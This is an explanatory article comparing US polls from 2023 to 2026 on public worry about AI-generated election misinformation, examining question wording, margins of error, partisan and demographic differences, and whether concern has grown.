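# Public worry about AI being used to spread election misinformation

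## What did the polls before the 2024 election ask, and what did they find?

Since 2023, polling organisations in the United States have asked adults whether they expect or fear that people will use artificial intelligence (AI) to spread election misinformation. Election misinformation covers false or misleading claims about candidates, campaigns, voting or results, whether or not the person spreading them knows they are false. The questions followed the arrival of generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, two years before the presidential election, and image generators and voice-cloning tools reached the general public at around the same time.

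Euronews' *Poll shows most US adults think AI will add to election misinformation*, an Associated Press report, describes several cases of Republicans using AI in their campaigns in 2023. In April the Republican National Committee released an ad made entirely with AI, showing boarded-up shops and armoured patrols in an imagined second Biden term. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida and a candidate for the nomination, promoted an ad in which Donald Trump appeared to hug the infectious disease specialist Anthony Fauci. The hug was a deepfake, which is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

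Three organisations ran the main national polls before the vote. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, polled first, in October 2023, together with the university's Harris School of Public Policy. Elon University in North Carolina followed in April 2024, and Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, in late August and early September. Their best-known figures are 58%, 78% and 57%, respectively. The pollsters asked different questions and added up the answers differently, so the gaps between these figures almost certainly don't mean that worry shot up and then collapsed within a year.

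### How the polls reach people, and how exact they are

All three pollsters used a probability panel, a standing group of people who take surveys and were recruited by random sampling, so nearly every adult had a chance of selection. Pew first draws a random sample of households from the Postal Service's address file, according to *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (Pew Research Center, 2024). It sends each household a letter and a small payment up front, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join. NORC's AmeriSpeak panel and the Ipsos KnowledgePanel, which Elon used, also recruit from addresses. Ipsos gives recruits without internet access a tablet and an internet connection.

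Most people who are invited still never take part. Of the panel members Pew invited to its 2024 survey, 91% answered, but the response rate drops to 3% when the count includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. The equivalent figure for AP-NORC (2023) was 2.8%. Pollsters then weight the answers, giving more influence to members of underrepresented groups, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and race. Weighting cannot correct for differences that pollsters don't measure. If people who join panels follow news about AI more closely than people who decline, the results will be off by an unknown amount.

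Many online polls use opt-in samples instead of random ones. Their respondents volunteered for online surveys, often through an advertisement or an email list. These polls can do about as well as others for some purposes, including election polling, but they are vulnerable to bogus respondents who click through to collect a reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put four trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents, and 18% fell for at least one. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* gives an example of how such respondents can distort findings. An opt-in poll in December 2023 found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own random panel a month later, 3% agreed.

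The most likely problem with questions about AI and elections is yea-saying, the habit of agreeing with whatever is asked. In Mercer's survey, 7% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. In an earlier Pew comparison with a similar test, the figure was 8% in opt-in samples and 1% to 2% in probability panels. People who answer this way will probably also choose "very likely" when a pollster describes a misuse of AI, though neither study tested AI questions. AP-NORC, Elon and Pew largely avoid the problem by recruiting at random.

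Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. The margin of sampling error is the range around a poll figure that accounts for this difference, usually at 95% confidence. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that a margin of plus or minus 3 points means about 95 of 100 results would be within 3 points of the population's true figure if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times.

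A poll's margin of error shrinks as the sample grows. It widens with weighting, because a heavily weighted poll relies on a few people to represent many. Statisticians measure this widening with the design effect, which is 1 for a simple random sample. Elon's design effect was 1.08, and AP-NORC's margin implies one of about 1.8. This is why AP-NORC reports a margin of 4.1 points and Elon one of 3.2, even though AP-NORC interviewed 1,017 adults and Elon 1,020.

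Comparing two polls takes a new margin, for the difference between them, and it is larger than the margin of either poll. The rule, which appears in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error*, is to square the two margins, add them and take the square root:

margin of the difference = √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

With margins of 4.1 points for AP-NORC and 3.2 for Elon, the margin for the difference between them is √(4.1² + 3.2²), or about 5.2 points. If the two polls had asked the same question, a four-point gap between their results could easily be chance, while an eight-point gap would be hard to explain that way. But the formula accounts only for chance. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator for such margins, carries a warning that they require a probability sample and do not address question wording, which is the bigger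 problem for polls on AI and elections.

### AP-NORC, October 2023: will AI spread more falsehood?

AP-NORC interviewed 1,017 adults between October 19 and 23, 2023, 72 by telephone and the rest online. Of these adults, 54% had heard or read only a little or nothing at all about AI chatbots and tools.

The pollsters asked whether AI "will do more to increase or decrease the spread of false or misleading ..." during the 2024 presidential election, or whether it would make little difference. Respondents could choose "a lot" or "a little" in either direction, and half of them saw the options in reverse order in case people favoured the first one listed. Of the respondents, 58% expected an increase, 34% expected not much difference and 6% expected a decrease. Those expecting an increase included 31% who said "a lot" and 26% who said "a little", which don't add up to 58% because of rounding.

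This is an expectation question, which asks how likely something is to happen. A person can think something is likely without being worried about it. A concern question asks how worried the respondent is, with answers such as "extremely or very concerned". AP-NORC blurred the two when it published the results. Its summary, *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), reports that 58% "are concerned" about AI increasing the spread of false information. Its press release of the same day, *There is bipartisan concern about the use of artificial intelligence* (2023), says the same 58% "believe" that it will. The press release is closer to what people answered, although the line above that figure describes the public as "worried".

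In the same AP-NORC poll, 83% said it would be a bad thing for candidates to use AI to make false or misleading images or videos for their ads, and 69% called it a very bad thing. Most of those who expected more misinformation therefore presumably disliked the prospect, which gives some support to reading their answers as worry. But people can disapprove of a practice without worrying much about it, and AP-NORC did not ask these respondents how worried they were. A respondent who picked "increase a little" may have expected only a small addition to a very large amount of existing misinformation.

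### Elon University, April 2024: will AI affect the outcome?

Elon polled 1,020 adults from April 19 to 21, 2024, three months after a robocall with a faked Biden voice reached voters in New Hampshire. It asked how likely it was that AI, used in three particular ways, "will affect the outcome of the presidential election in November", a stronger claim than the one AP-NORC asked about. Respondents could answer very likely, somewhat likely, not very likely, not at all likely or not sure.

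Some 73% thought it very or somewhat likely that manipulation of social media, for example through fake accounts or bots, would affect the outcome. The share was 70% for AI-generated fake information, video or audio, and 62% for targeting some voters to persuade them not to vote. In *AI & Politics '24*, the university's report on the poll, Rainie and Husser lead with the finding that 78% thought at least one of the three likely.

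"Affect the outcome" is ambiguous. One respondent may take it to mean that AI will change who wins, another that it will move some votes. A third may ignore the phrase and answer only whether the abuse will happen. Rainie and Husser also leave out the outcome in their page of headline numbers, where they write that 70% "believe AI will be used to generate fake information".

The poll also contained a broader question, on whether AI would help or hurt the election process. The full results, in Elon University's *AI and elections, politics and democracy* (2024), were as follows:

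- greatly or somewhat hurt: 39%
- greatly or somewhat help: 5%
- not much of an effect: 17%
- not sure: 37%

That 39% looks surprisingly low next to the 78%. Even if everyone who said "hurt" also named at least one likely abuse, another 39% of adults thought an abuse was likely to affect the outcome but did not say that AI would hurt the election. So at least half of the people in Elon's headline figure did not make the general judgement that it seems to imply. Many of them were probably unsure.

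One plausible explanation is that people recognise a harm when a pollster describes it, without having a settled view of the technology as a whole. The order of the questions may also have contributed. The questionnaire lists the help-or-hurt item early, then several items about people's ability to spot altered photos, video and audio, and then the three abuses, so respondents were already thinking about fakes when they reached the abuses. Elon did not test a different order, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

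Elon University's poll asked Americans what they thought was likely, and the word "fear" came from the publicity. The university titled its news release *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence*. In his Independent article *Wide majority of Americans worry AI will be used*, Bowden reported that more than seven in ten were concerned.

### Pew, August to September 2024: how concerned are people?

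Pew put an actual concern question. From August 26 to September 2, 2024, it asked how concerned people were that "people or organizations seeking to influence the presidential election" would use AI to create and distribute fake or misleading information about the candidates and their campaigns. The detailed results are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 153 September 2024 Final Topline* (2024):

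- extremely concerned: 30%
- very concerned: 27%
- somewhat concerned: 25%
- not too concerned: 5%
- not at all concerned: 1%
- not sure: 10%

The headline figure of 57% is the sum of the first two lines. It hardly differed between the parties, but older people were more concerned than younger ones.

Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* gives the number of respondents as 9,720, which is how many people took the full survey. Only a random half of them, 4,878 people, got the questions about AI, while the other half answered questions about technology companies. The published margin of error of 1.3 points applies to the full sample. For the half asked about AI, it is roughly 1.8 points, still much smaller than AP-NORC's or Elon's.

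A question about concern is ambiguous because concern depends on both how likely something seems and how bad it would be. Pew's wording covers only falsehoods about candidates and campaigns, so strictly speaking it excludes a fake notice about polling hours or a fabricated video of ballot-stuffing. It is doubtful that respondents made that distinction.

Just before the concern question, Pew asked the same people how they thought AI would be used during the campaign. Some 39% said mostly for bad purposes, 5% said mostly for good, 27% said about equally for both, and 28% were not sure. Elon also got 39% for "hurt" and 5% for "help". The match is partly a coincidence, because Pew asked about uses and Elon about effects, and their middle options differed as well. The large gap between pessimists and optimists is probably real, since both pollsters found a ratio of about eight to one despite using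 different panels and wording. Both also found a large group with no opinion.

The "not sure" group is large partly because the pollsters offered that answer. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 153 September 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2024) lists "Not sure" as an explicit choice, on screen and over the phone, and Elon's results have a "not sure" column for most questions. AP-NORC's question did not offer the option, and 1% said they did not know. Some of AP-NORC's 58%, and some of its 34%, would likely have chosen "not sure" if they had been offered it.

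### Why one poll gives 78% and another 57%

The table shows which answers go into each headline figure, and how many people gave the strongest answer available.

| Poll | Subject | Headline | Answers added together | Strongest answer alone | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2023 | Spread of false information | 58% | Increase a lot, a little | 31% | 1% |
| Elon University, April 2024 | Manipulation of social media | 73% | Very, somewhat likely | 37% | 16% |
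| Elon University, April 2024 | Fake information, video or audio | 70% | Very, somewhat likely | 37% | 16% |
| Elon University, April 2024 | Persuading some voters not to vote | 62% | Very, somewhat likely | 26% | 18% |
| Pew Research Center, August–September 2024 | Fake information on candidates and campaigns | 57% | Extremely, very concerned | 30% | 10% |

Elon's 78% includes anyone who rated at least one of the three abuses as likely, which puts it five points above the highest figure for a single abuse. Including "somewhat likely" answers has a much larger effect, since without them the highest figure for a single abuse falls from 73% to 37%. Rainie and Husser do not report how many people called at least one abuse "very likely", but the share must be between 37% and 78%.

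Pew's 57% leaves out the 25% who were "somewhat concerned". Including them raises the figure to 82%, a little above Elon's, which already includes people who answered "somewhat likely". The two answers are not equivalent, and Pew's scale has two steps above "somewhat" where Elon's has one. The 57% is the better measure of how many people were seriously worried, and the 82% of how many were worried at all.

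Even with matching cut-offs, the pollsters would be measuring different things: how much falsehood people expect, whether they expect it to affect the result, whether they think AI will do the election more harm than good, and how much the prospect worries them. A voter's answers can therefore differ between polls without being inconsistent. A voter who expects a flood of AI fakes but thinks nobody will fall for them would answer "increase a lot" to AP-NORC, "not very likely" to Elon, and perhaps "not too concerned" to Pew. A voter who thinks a convincing last-minute fake is improbable but would be disastrous might tell AP-NORC that AI will not make much difference and answer "extremely concerned" to Pew.

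For the same reason, AP-NORC's 58% in October 2023 and Pew's 57% in August and September 2024 do not show that worry held steady. The one-point gap is well within the combined margin of about 4.5 points, but that margin applies only to a change in answers to the same question. Pew has no earlier figure of its own for worry about AI fakes in an election, and its 2023 finding on concern about AI in daily life cannot stand in for one. It appears to have asked nothing about AI and elections in 2023. Its survey that summer, Pew Research Center (2023), asked whether AI helps or hurts in areas such as finding accurate information online and looking after one's health. In February 2024 Pew asked about trust in ChatGPT as a source on the election, and Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024) reports that about four in ten Americans did not trust what the chatbot told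 them.

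## Do Republicans and Democrats differ, and who worries most?

Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried about AI fakes in the 2024 election. Pew Research Center found that 56% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to spread fake information on the candidates, and that 41% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats thought people would use AI mostly for bad purposes during the campaign. Both groups include independents who lean toward the party. In Elon University's poll, 78% thought at least one abuse of AI was likely to affect the outcome, and Rainie and Husser saw no notable difference between the parties.

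The parties were still close in March 2026, when Marist Poll (2026) asked how likely it was that AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about that year's midterms. Among registered voters, 86% of Democrats, 81% of Republicans and 88% of independents said it was "likely" or "very likely".

### How large a party gap has to be

Pew's two-point gap is too small to show that Democrats were more worried than Republicans. Each party is only part of the sample, so its margin of error is larger. For example, a February 2026 poll on other subjects had margins of 4.0 points for all 1,133 adults, 6.1 for the 541 Democrats and 6.4 for the 378 Republicans (AP-NORC, 2026). Combining the party margins as if they came from two separate polls gives a margin of about 8.8 points for the difference between the parties. In a poll of that size, an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

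Pew measured the gap between the parties more precisely because it asked 4,878 people. If each party made up a little under half of them, the margin of error for the gap was about 4 points. Democrats could then have been up to 6 points more concerned than Republicans, or Republicans up to 2 points more concerned than Democrats, but a gap of 10 points is very unlikely.

Marist's five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is about as large as chance would produce. The parties differ much more clearly on the strongest answer, "very likely", which 55% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans chose. That 13-point difference exceeds the margin of error of roughly 7 points.

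### Where the parties disagreed in 2023 and 2024

Republicans and Democrats did differ on Elon's broader question of whether AI would help or hurt the election process. 49% of Republicans said it would hurt, compared with 38% of Democrats. The overall figure was 39%, so the share among people who belonged to neither party must have been well below both. If the three groups were equally large, it was about 30%.

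The Republican figure may reflect distrust of elections as much as views of AI. In the same poll, 60% of Republicans lacked confidence that votes would be accurately cast and counted, while 83% of Democrats were confident. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to doubt that they themselves would get accurate news about the election (39% to 17%) and to think that AI systems' political answers were biased against Republicans (36% to 15%). Someone who distrusts the vote count, the news and the chatbots has several reasons to answer "hurt". Rainie and Husser don't report whether the same people gave all these answers.

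Pew also found that 84% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought companies like Facebook, X, TikTok and Google had a responsibility to prevent misuse of their platforms to influence the election. The Republican share had risen from 64% in 2020. The question covered every kind of misuse, not just AI. In both parties, most people doubted the companies would prevent misuse, with 80% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats having little or no confidence that they would.

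AP-NORC's 2023 poll found a similar pattern for AI specifically. According to Associated Press' *Most adults think AI will add to election misinformation in 2024* (2023), Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to give social media companies a lot of responsibility for preventing AI-generated misinformation, but the parties generally agreed about the responsibility of AI developers, the news media and the federal government. The disagreement seems mainly about social media. One plausible reason is the long-standing Republican complaint that platforms use moderation to silence conservatives, but neither pollster tested this.

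Republicans and Democrats disagreed much less about what candidates should be allowed to do. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats said it would be bad for presidential candidates to make false or misleading images or videos with AI. Smaller majorities, 56% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats, said it would be bad for candidates to use a chatbot to answer voters' questions.

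Remedies were popular in both parties too. AP-NORC describes the support as bipartisan but gives only overall figures, not results by party. In its poll, 66% favoured a federal ban on false or misleading AI images in political ads, 65% wanted technology companies to label AI content, and 62% wanted politicians to pledge not to use it in their campaigns. Labels may have been slightly more popular among Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Republicans less confident than Democrats in spotting AI deepfakes* (2024) reports that, in a poll by the British research firm Savanta, 72% of Republican voters and 66% of Democratic voters said public figures should clearly label AI or manipulated images.

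In Elon University's survey, 93% wanted some penalty for a candidate who maliciously faked photos, video or audio. Republicans were more likely than Democrats (17% to 8%) to choose a serious fine over removal from office or prosecution. On deepfakes in general, Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* reports that 84% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats supported protections for people's voices and likenesses. The university calls these two figures statistically indistinguishable.

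By the 2026 midterms, opposition to one kind of deepfake was so widespread that it left little room for a party gap. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,568 likely voters for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. Some 95% said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 93% still said so if the campaign disclosed the AI. Even if the other 5% all belonged to a party with 40% of the voters, about seven in eight of that party's voters would have objected to the undisclosed video.

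### The 2026 divide over AI in general

Democrats have become more negative than Republicans about AI as a whole. In a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively in 2024. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the figure had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. Joe Biden was president during the earlier survey and Donald Trump during the later one, so much of the change could reflect people trusting a government run by their own party. That cannot explain all of it, because Democrats also lost confidence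 in the companies that develop AI, while Republicans gained some. The parties had been level on that question in 2024.

Some polls find a wide gap between the parties, but *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, found Republicans and Democrats almost equally likely to see AI as a serious risk to society. The table compares this result with those of Marist, Pew, YouGov and two other polls: a probability panel reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a Siena University and New York Times poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

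| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% | 24 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% | 80% | 22 |
| Siena and New York Times, May 2026 | AI is mostly bad | 27% | 42% | 15 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 61% | 74% | 13 |
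| Marist Poll, March 2026 | AI content very likely to spread election misinformation | 42% | 55% | 13 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI will harm the accuracy of online news and information | 45% | 57% | 12 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 53% | 65% | 12 |
| Marist Poll, March 2026 | AI content likely or very likely to spread election misinformation | 81% | 86% | 5 |
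| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 36% | 41% | 5 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 47% | 49% | 2 |

The gaps between the parties vary too much for chance alone to explain them. Eom and colleagues polled earliest, so the parties may have moved apart since. Question wording also matters, because Annenberg found gaps of 5 and 22 points in the same survey. A Republican and a Democrat can expect similar harm from AI and still disagree about whether the government should step in.

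The general partisan divide probably now extends to the election question, but only in how strongly people answer. Large majorities of both parties expect AI to spread election misinformation, and Democrats are more certain of it. Annenberg's question about online news and information, the closest in subject, shows a similar gap of 12 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

It is harder to say whether this difference is new. The 2024 reports from Pew and Elon give party figures only for combined answers, so the parties could already have differed in their strongest answers. Republicans were more negative than Democrats on Elon's help-or-hurt question, which makes a long-standing Democratic lead less likely. Marist also polled six months before YouGov, and the parties may have moved further apart between the two polls.

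### Does each party picture the other as the offender?

Republicans and Democrats may agree because the pollsters named no culprit. Pew asked about unnamed people and organisations seeking to influence the election, and Marist asked only about the content. Supporters of each party can imagine the other party making the fakes, and both will say they are worried.

Marist's poll offers some indirect evidence. It asked people to choose the biggest threat to safe and accurate elections from a list:

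- voter fraud: 57% of Republicans, 15% of Democrats
- voter suppression: 7% of Republicans, 41% of Democrats
- misleading information: 19% of Republicans, 29% of Democrats
- foreign interference: 9% of Republicans, 8% of Democrats

Republicans have long accused Democrats of tolerating fraud, and Democrats have long accused Republicans of suppressing votes. The parties differ widely in how much they worry about these two problems, but almost equally fear foreign interference, which comes from outside the country. This is consistent with the explanation that the parties divide over problems they blame on each other. A simpler explanation could also be that politicians have campaigned on fraud and suppression for years but much less on AI fakes, so voters have had no party line to follow on AI.

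The 2026 campaign gave Democrats more reason to imagine Republicans as the ones using AI to mislead voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that few Democrats were using AI in their ads. By June, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), attack ads with AI-generated scenes were widespread, and Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they won Congress. If people do imagine the other party using AI this way, Democrats should have become more worried than Republicans. Marist's 13-point gap in "very likely" answers is consistent with this, but Democrats' greater wariness of AI in general would produce the same gap.

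None of these polls asked people whom they expected to misuse AI. Asking them directly would help test the explanation, but an experiment would be a stronger test. A pollster could randomly assign respondents to versions of the question that name Republican campaigns, Democratic campaigns, a foreign government or nobody. If the explanation is right, each party's supporters would worry most about the other party's campaigns, and the two groups would agree only when the question named a foreign government or nobody.

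### Age, education, income and race

Age made a much larger difference than party in Pew's 2024 poll. Among people aged 65 and over, 68% were extremely or very concerned about AI fakes, compared with 48% of adults under 30.

All age groups, however, were about equally likely to say that people would use AI mostly for bad purposes. Among those 65 and over, 39% were not sure how people would use it, compared with 17% of adults under 30. The younger group more often expected an even mix of good and bad. Many older people were therefore worried without having a clear prediction. They may care more about elections, or feel less able to spot a fake. Elon did find that adults aged 18 to 34 were more confident than older people that they could detect one.

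On broader questions about AI in 2026, younger adults were more pessimistic than older ones. Annenberg found that 63% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the accuracy of online news and information, compared with 43% of those 65 and over. Gottfried et al. and Eom et al. also found that the youngest adults were the most negative about how AI will affect society. On Marist's election question, the age groups hardly differed, with 83% of adults under 30 and 85% of those 60 and over saying AI misinformation was likely.

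In Elon's poll, the people most likely to expect AI abuses to affect the 2024 outcome were those aged 65 and over, White people, people with at least some college education and people in households earning more than $100,000. Adults aged 18 to 34, Black and Hispanic people, people with household incomes below $50,000 and people who had never gone to college were more likely to say "not sure". Some groups may therefore appear less worried partly because fewer of their members have an opinion. Familiarity with AI probably matters too, since AP-NORC found in 2023 that 66% of people who knew more about AI tools expected them to increase misinformation, compared with 51% of those who knew less.

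Marist's poll gives a rough check, because fewer than 1% of its respondents were unsure. Its education gap is small, at 87% of college graduates and 84% of everyone else, and its income gap is 86% to 81%. But 54% of people in households earning $50,000 or more said "very likely", compared with 40% of those earning less. This suggests some people who would have told Elon "not sure" gave Marist the milder "likely".

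The racial difference doesn't disappear in the same way. Among Black adults, 76% thought AI misinformation likely, compared with 84% of Latino and 86% of White adults. Only 34% said "very likely", compared with 50% of White adults, a 16-point gap that is well outside the margin of error of roughly 9 points. Black voters lean heavily Democratic, so party can't explain why Black adults were less certain than White adults.

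## Has the worry grown since 2023?

Nobody can say for certain whether the worry has grown, because no pollster appears to have published answers to the same question about AI and election misinformation from two different years. To show that opinion has changed, a pollster has to repeat the wording and answer options, recruit respondents in the same way, and find a difference too large to be due to chance.

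Worry about AI being used to spread election misinformation was already widespread when pollsters first asked about it. It has probably not changed dramatically since, although polls could easily have missed a rise of a few points. Pollsters have repeated several questions on related subjects, such as AI as a source of information and foreign interference in elections, and the answers show no sign of a large rise in worry between 2024 and 2026.

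### Why 58%, 78% and 85% are not a trend

The share of people worried was 58% in AP-NORC's October 2023 poll, 78% in Elon University's April 2024 poll and 85% in Marist Poll's *Many Americans Confident in Fair Elections This November* (2026). These figures come from different pollsters, so they don't necessarily show a trend. If they did, worry would have grown by almost half in under two and a half years.

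But Marist, which polled 1,591 adults in March 2026, asked about a much weaker claim, that AI content "will spread misinformation related to November's elections". A single AI video containing a false claim would make that true. AP-NORC and Elon asked about larger effects, on the overall spread of falsehoods and on the election outcome respectively.

In AP-NORC's poll, 34% of respondents thought AI would not make much difference. Many of them may have expected AI fakes but thought voters already faced so much falsehood that a little more would hardly matter. They could have answered "likely" to Marist without changing their minds. If the 58% who expected an increase also answered "likely", Marist's figure could have been anywhere from 58% to 92%, depending on how many of the 34% did the same, even if no one's opinion had changed since October 2023.

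The answer options differed too. Elon offered "not sure", which 16% chose, while Marist recorded "unsure" only when a respondent volunteered it. Leaving the unsure out of Elon's results gives:

- fake information, video or audio: 70 / (100 − 16) = 83%
- manipulation of social media: 73 / (100 − 16) = 87%

Marist's 85% falls between the two. The calculation may wrongly assume that unsure people would have split like everyone else, but it suggests that the missing option could account for most of the apparent rise. After the same adjustment, the gap in "very likely" answers is smaller, with 44% for Elon and 50% for Marist. People may have become a little more certain. They may also have found it easier to be certain that AI would spread misinformation than that it would affect an election.

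Another 2026 poll shows how much such details can matter. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans are not confident in election integrity* reports that 76% of Americans thought false information about the 2026 elections would probably spread, whatever its source. That is nine points lower than Marist's figure, but it should be at least as high, because anyone who expects AI to spread election misinformation must also expect election misinformation to spread. The gap must therefore come from differences in the questions, samples or dates.

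Marist also recruited people differently from AP-NORC and Elon, which used probability panels. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) lists 208 interviews by telephone, 615 by text and 768 online. The online respondents came from panels combined by the company Cint. Such panels consist largely of volunteers, so almost half of Marist's sample was close to an opt-in sample. Marist removed online respondents who failed either of two attention checks.

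A tendency to answer "likely" regardless of the question probably explains little of the 85%. In the same survey, 50% thought voter fraud unlikely, and 42% thought it unlikely that many people would show up to vote and be told they were not eligible.

Marist prints a table of earlier results for questions it has asked before, including those on fraud and eligibility. The AI question has no such table, so Marist appears to have asked it for the first time in March 2026. If Marist asks it again before the 2028 election, the answers could show how worry has changed.

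### What AP-NORC found in 2024 and 2026

The closest thing to a repeated measure is a pair of polls that AP-NORC ran with USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data. The first surveyed 1,019 adults from July 29 to August 8, 2024, and the second surveyed 1,036 adults from July 29 to August 10, 2026. Many of the questions were identical in both polls, and some had also been asked in a similar poll in September 2020, before generative AI reached the general public. The table gives results from AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026).

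| Answer | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI's effect on how they get information | not asked | 52% | 47% |
| Not very or not at all confident that information from AI is reliable and factual | not asked | 64% | 49% |
| Extremely or very concerned about foreign governments influencing the news and information Americans see | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Not likely to consider information factual if they have seen a photo or video of it | 18% | 22% | 26% |
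| Easy to know whether information about the coming election is true | 38% | 38% | 30% |
| Easy to know whether information in general is true | 41% | 36% | 37% |
| Easy to find factual information on how to register to vote | 68% | 71% | 63% |
| Follow information about elections and politics extremely or very closely | 48% | 52% | 41% |

The first row is the only one that measures concern about AI directly, and it fell by five points. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 4.1 points. Assuming the same margin for the 2024 poll, which was almost the same size, the margin for the difference is:

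√(4.1² + 4.1²) = 5.8 points

A five-point fall is within that range, so concern may not have changed. A small rise is also possible, but a large one is very unlikely. The share who were more excited rose only slightly, from 9% to 11%.

### Less distrust of AI's answers

Distrust of AI information fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in a later poll with the same wording, a drop far too large to be due to chance. AP-NORC had found 61% in October 2023, but it asked then only about "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Bing Chat", while the 2024 question also covered AI search results. The three-point rise between 2023 and 2024 therefore means little.

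Other answers moved in the same direction. The share who thought chatbots' results were rarely or never based on facts fell from 51% to 41%, and daily use of chatbots for information about the government rose from 6% to 11%. People may have become more comfortable with AI tools as they used them, or the tools may have become more accurate. Confidence still remained low, and AP-NORC's research director, Dan Malato, said in a press release that "widespread skepticism remains" (AP-NORC, 2026).

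This doesn't mean that people worry less about AI fakes in elections. Someone who trusts a chatbot to explain a ballot measure can still fear that a campaign will use AI to fake a video of its opponent. The confidence question covers accidental errors by a tool people choose to consult, while election misinformation reaches people who never asked for it.

### Harder to tell what is true about the election

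The share who found it easy to know whether election information was true fell from 38% to 30%. The share who said the same of candidates' statements fell more, from 36% to 25%. Three details in the same polls are evidence against AI as the cause.

The 2024 figure matched the one from 2020. If AI fakes had made election information harder to judge, some of the effect should have appeared by 2024, when generative AI had been widely available for almost two years. People also reported more trouble finding factual information on how to register to vote, which AI fakes can hardly explain. When AP-NORC asked about information in general, without mentioning an election, the share who found it easy to know what was true did not fall.

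A more likely explanation is that the 2024 question concerned a presidential election and the 2026 question the midterms. Americans pay less attention to midterms, as the last row of the table suggests, and they know less about the candidates. Few of those who stopped finding it easy switched to "difficult", which rose only from 34% to 37%. AP-NORC would need to ask again in 2028 to distinguish a lasting decline from the ordinary difference between presidential and midterm years.

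### Photos, videos and foreign governments

The results on photos and videos are the best hint that people have become warier of fakes. The share who would not be likely to consider information factual after seeing a photo or video of it rose from 18% in 2020 to 26% in 2026. Chance is unlikely to explain that eight-point rise, though it could easily explain the four-point rise since 2024. AI may well be part of the reason, but the question did not mention it, and people have also become less inclined to accept other kinds of proof. The share extremely or very likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it fell from 63% to 49% over the same six years.

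AP-NORC's question on foreign governments is the closest to a repeated question about concern over election misinformation. Worry about foreign governments promoting division on social media went from 45% in 2024 to 48% in 2026, a change within the margin of error. If people had become much more afraid of AI fakes, they would probably have become more afraid of foreign influence too, because foreign governments are among the obvious suspects. But they might instead have worried more about American campaigns, which this question doesn't cover.

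In a slide of key findings published with the 2026 results, AP-NORC wrote that concern about AI's role in spreading misinformation "remains elevated", but the questionnaire contains no question about that. The closest items are one on concern and excitement about AI and two new ones on what AI will do in future. In the new items, 34% thought AI would make it harder to know what information about the government is true, and 35% thought it would make it harder to correct false information before it spreads widely. The first item shows no rise in concern, and the new ones have no earlier results for comparison, so "remains elevated" should not count as evidence of a trend.

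### Pessimism about AI in general

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI in general, which might suggest that worry about its use in elections has grown too. AP-NORC found that 52% of adults thought AI would do more to hurt than help society over the next ten years, up from 44% in a September 2025 survey of 3,154 adults.

That rise may have little to do with misinformation, however. The steepest increase in the same set of questions was for harm to the environment, from 33% to 44%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found something similar when it polled nearly the same people in the spring and summer of 2026. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error.

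Annenberg's design is unusually good for detecting change because 1,241 of its roughly 1,300 respondents took part both times. Comparing the same people's answers removes most of the chance differences between samples. A pollster who asked such a group about AI and election misinformation before each election could detect shifts that separate polls of 1,000 people would miss.

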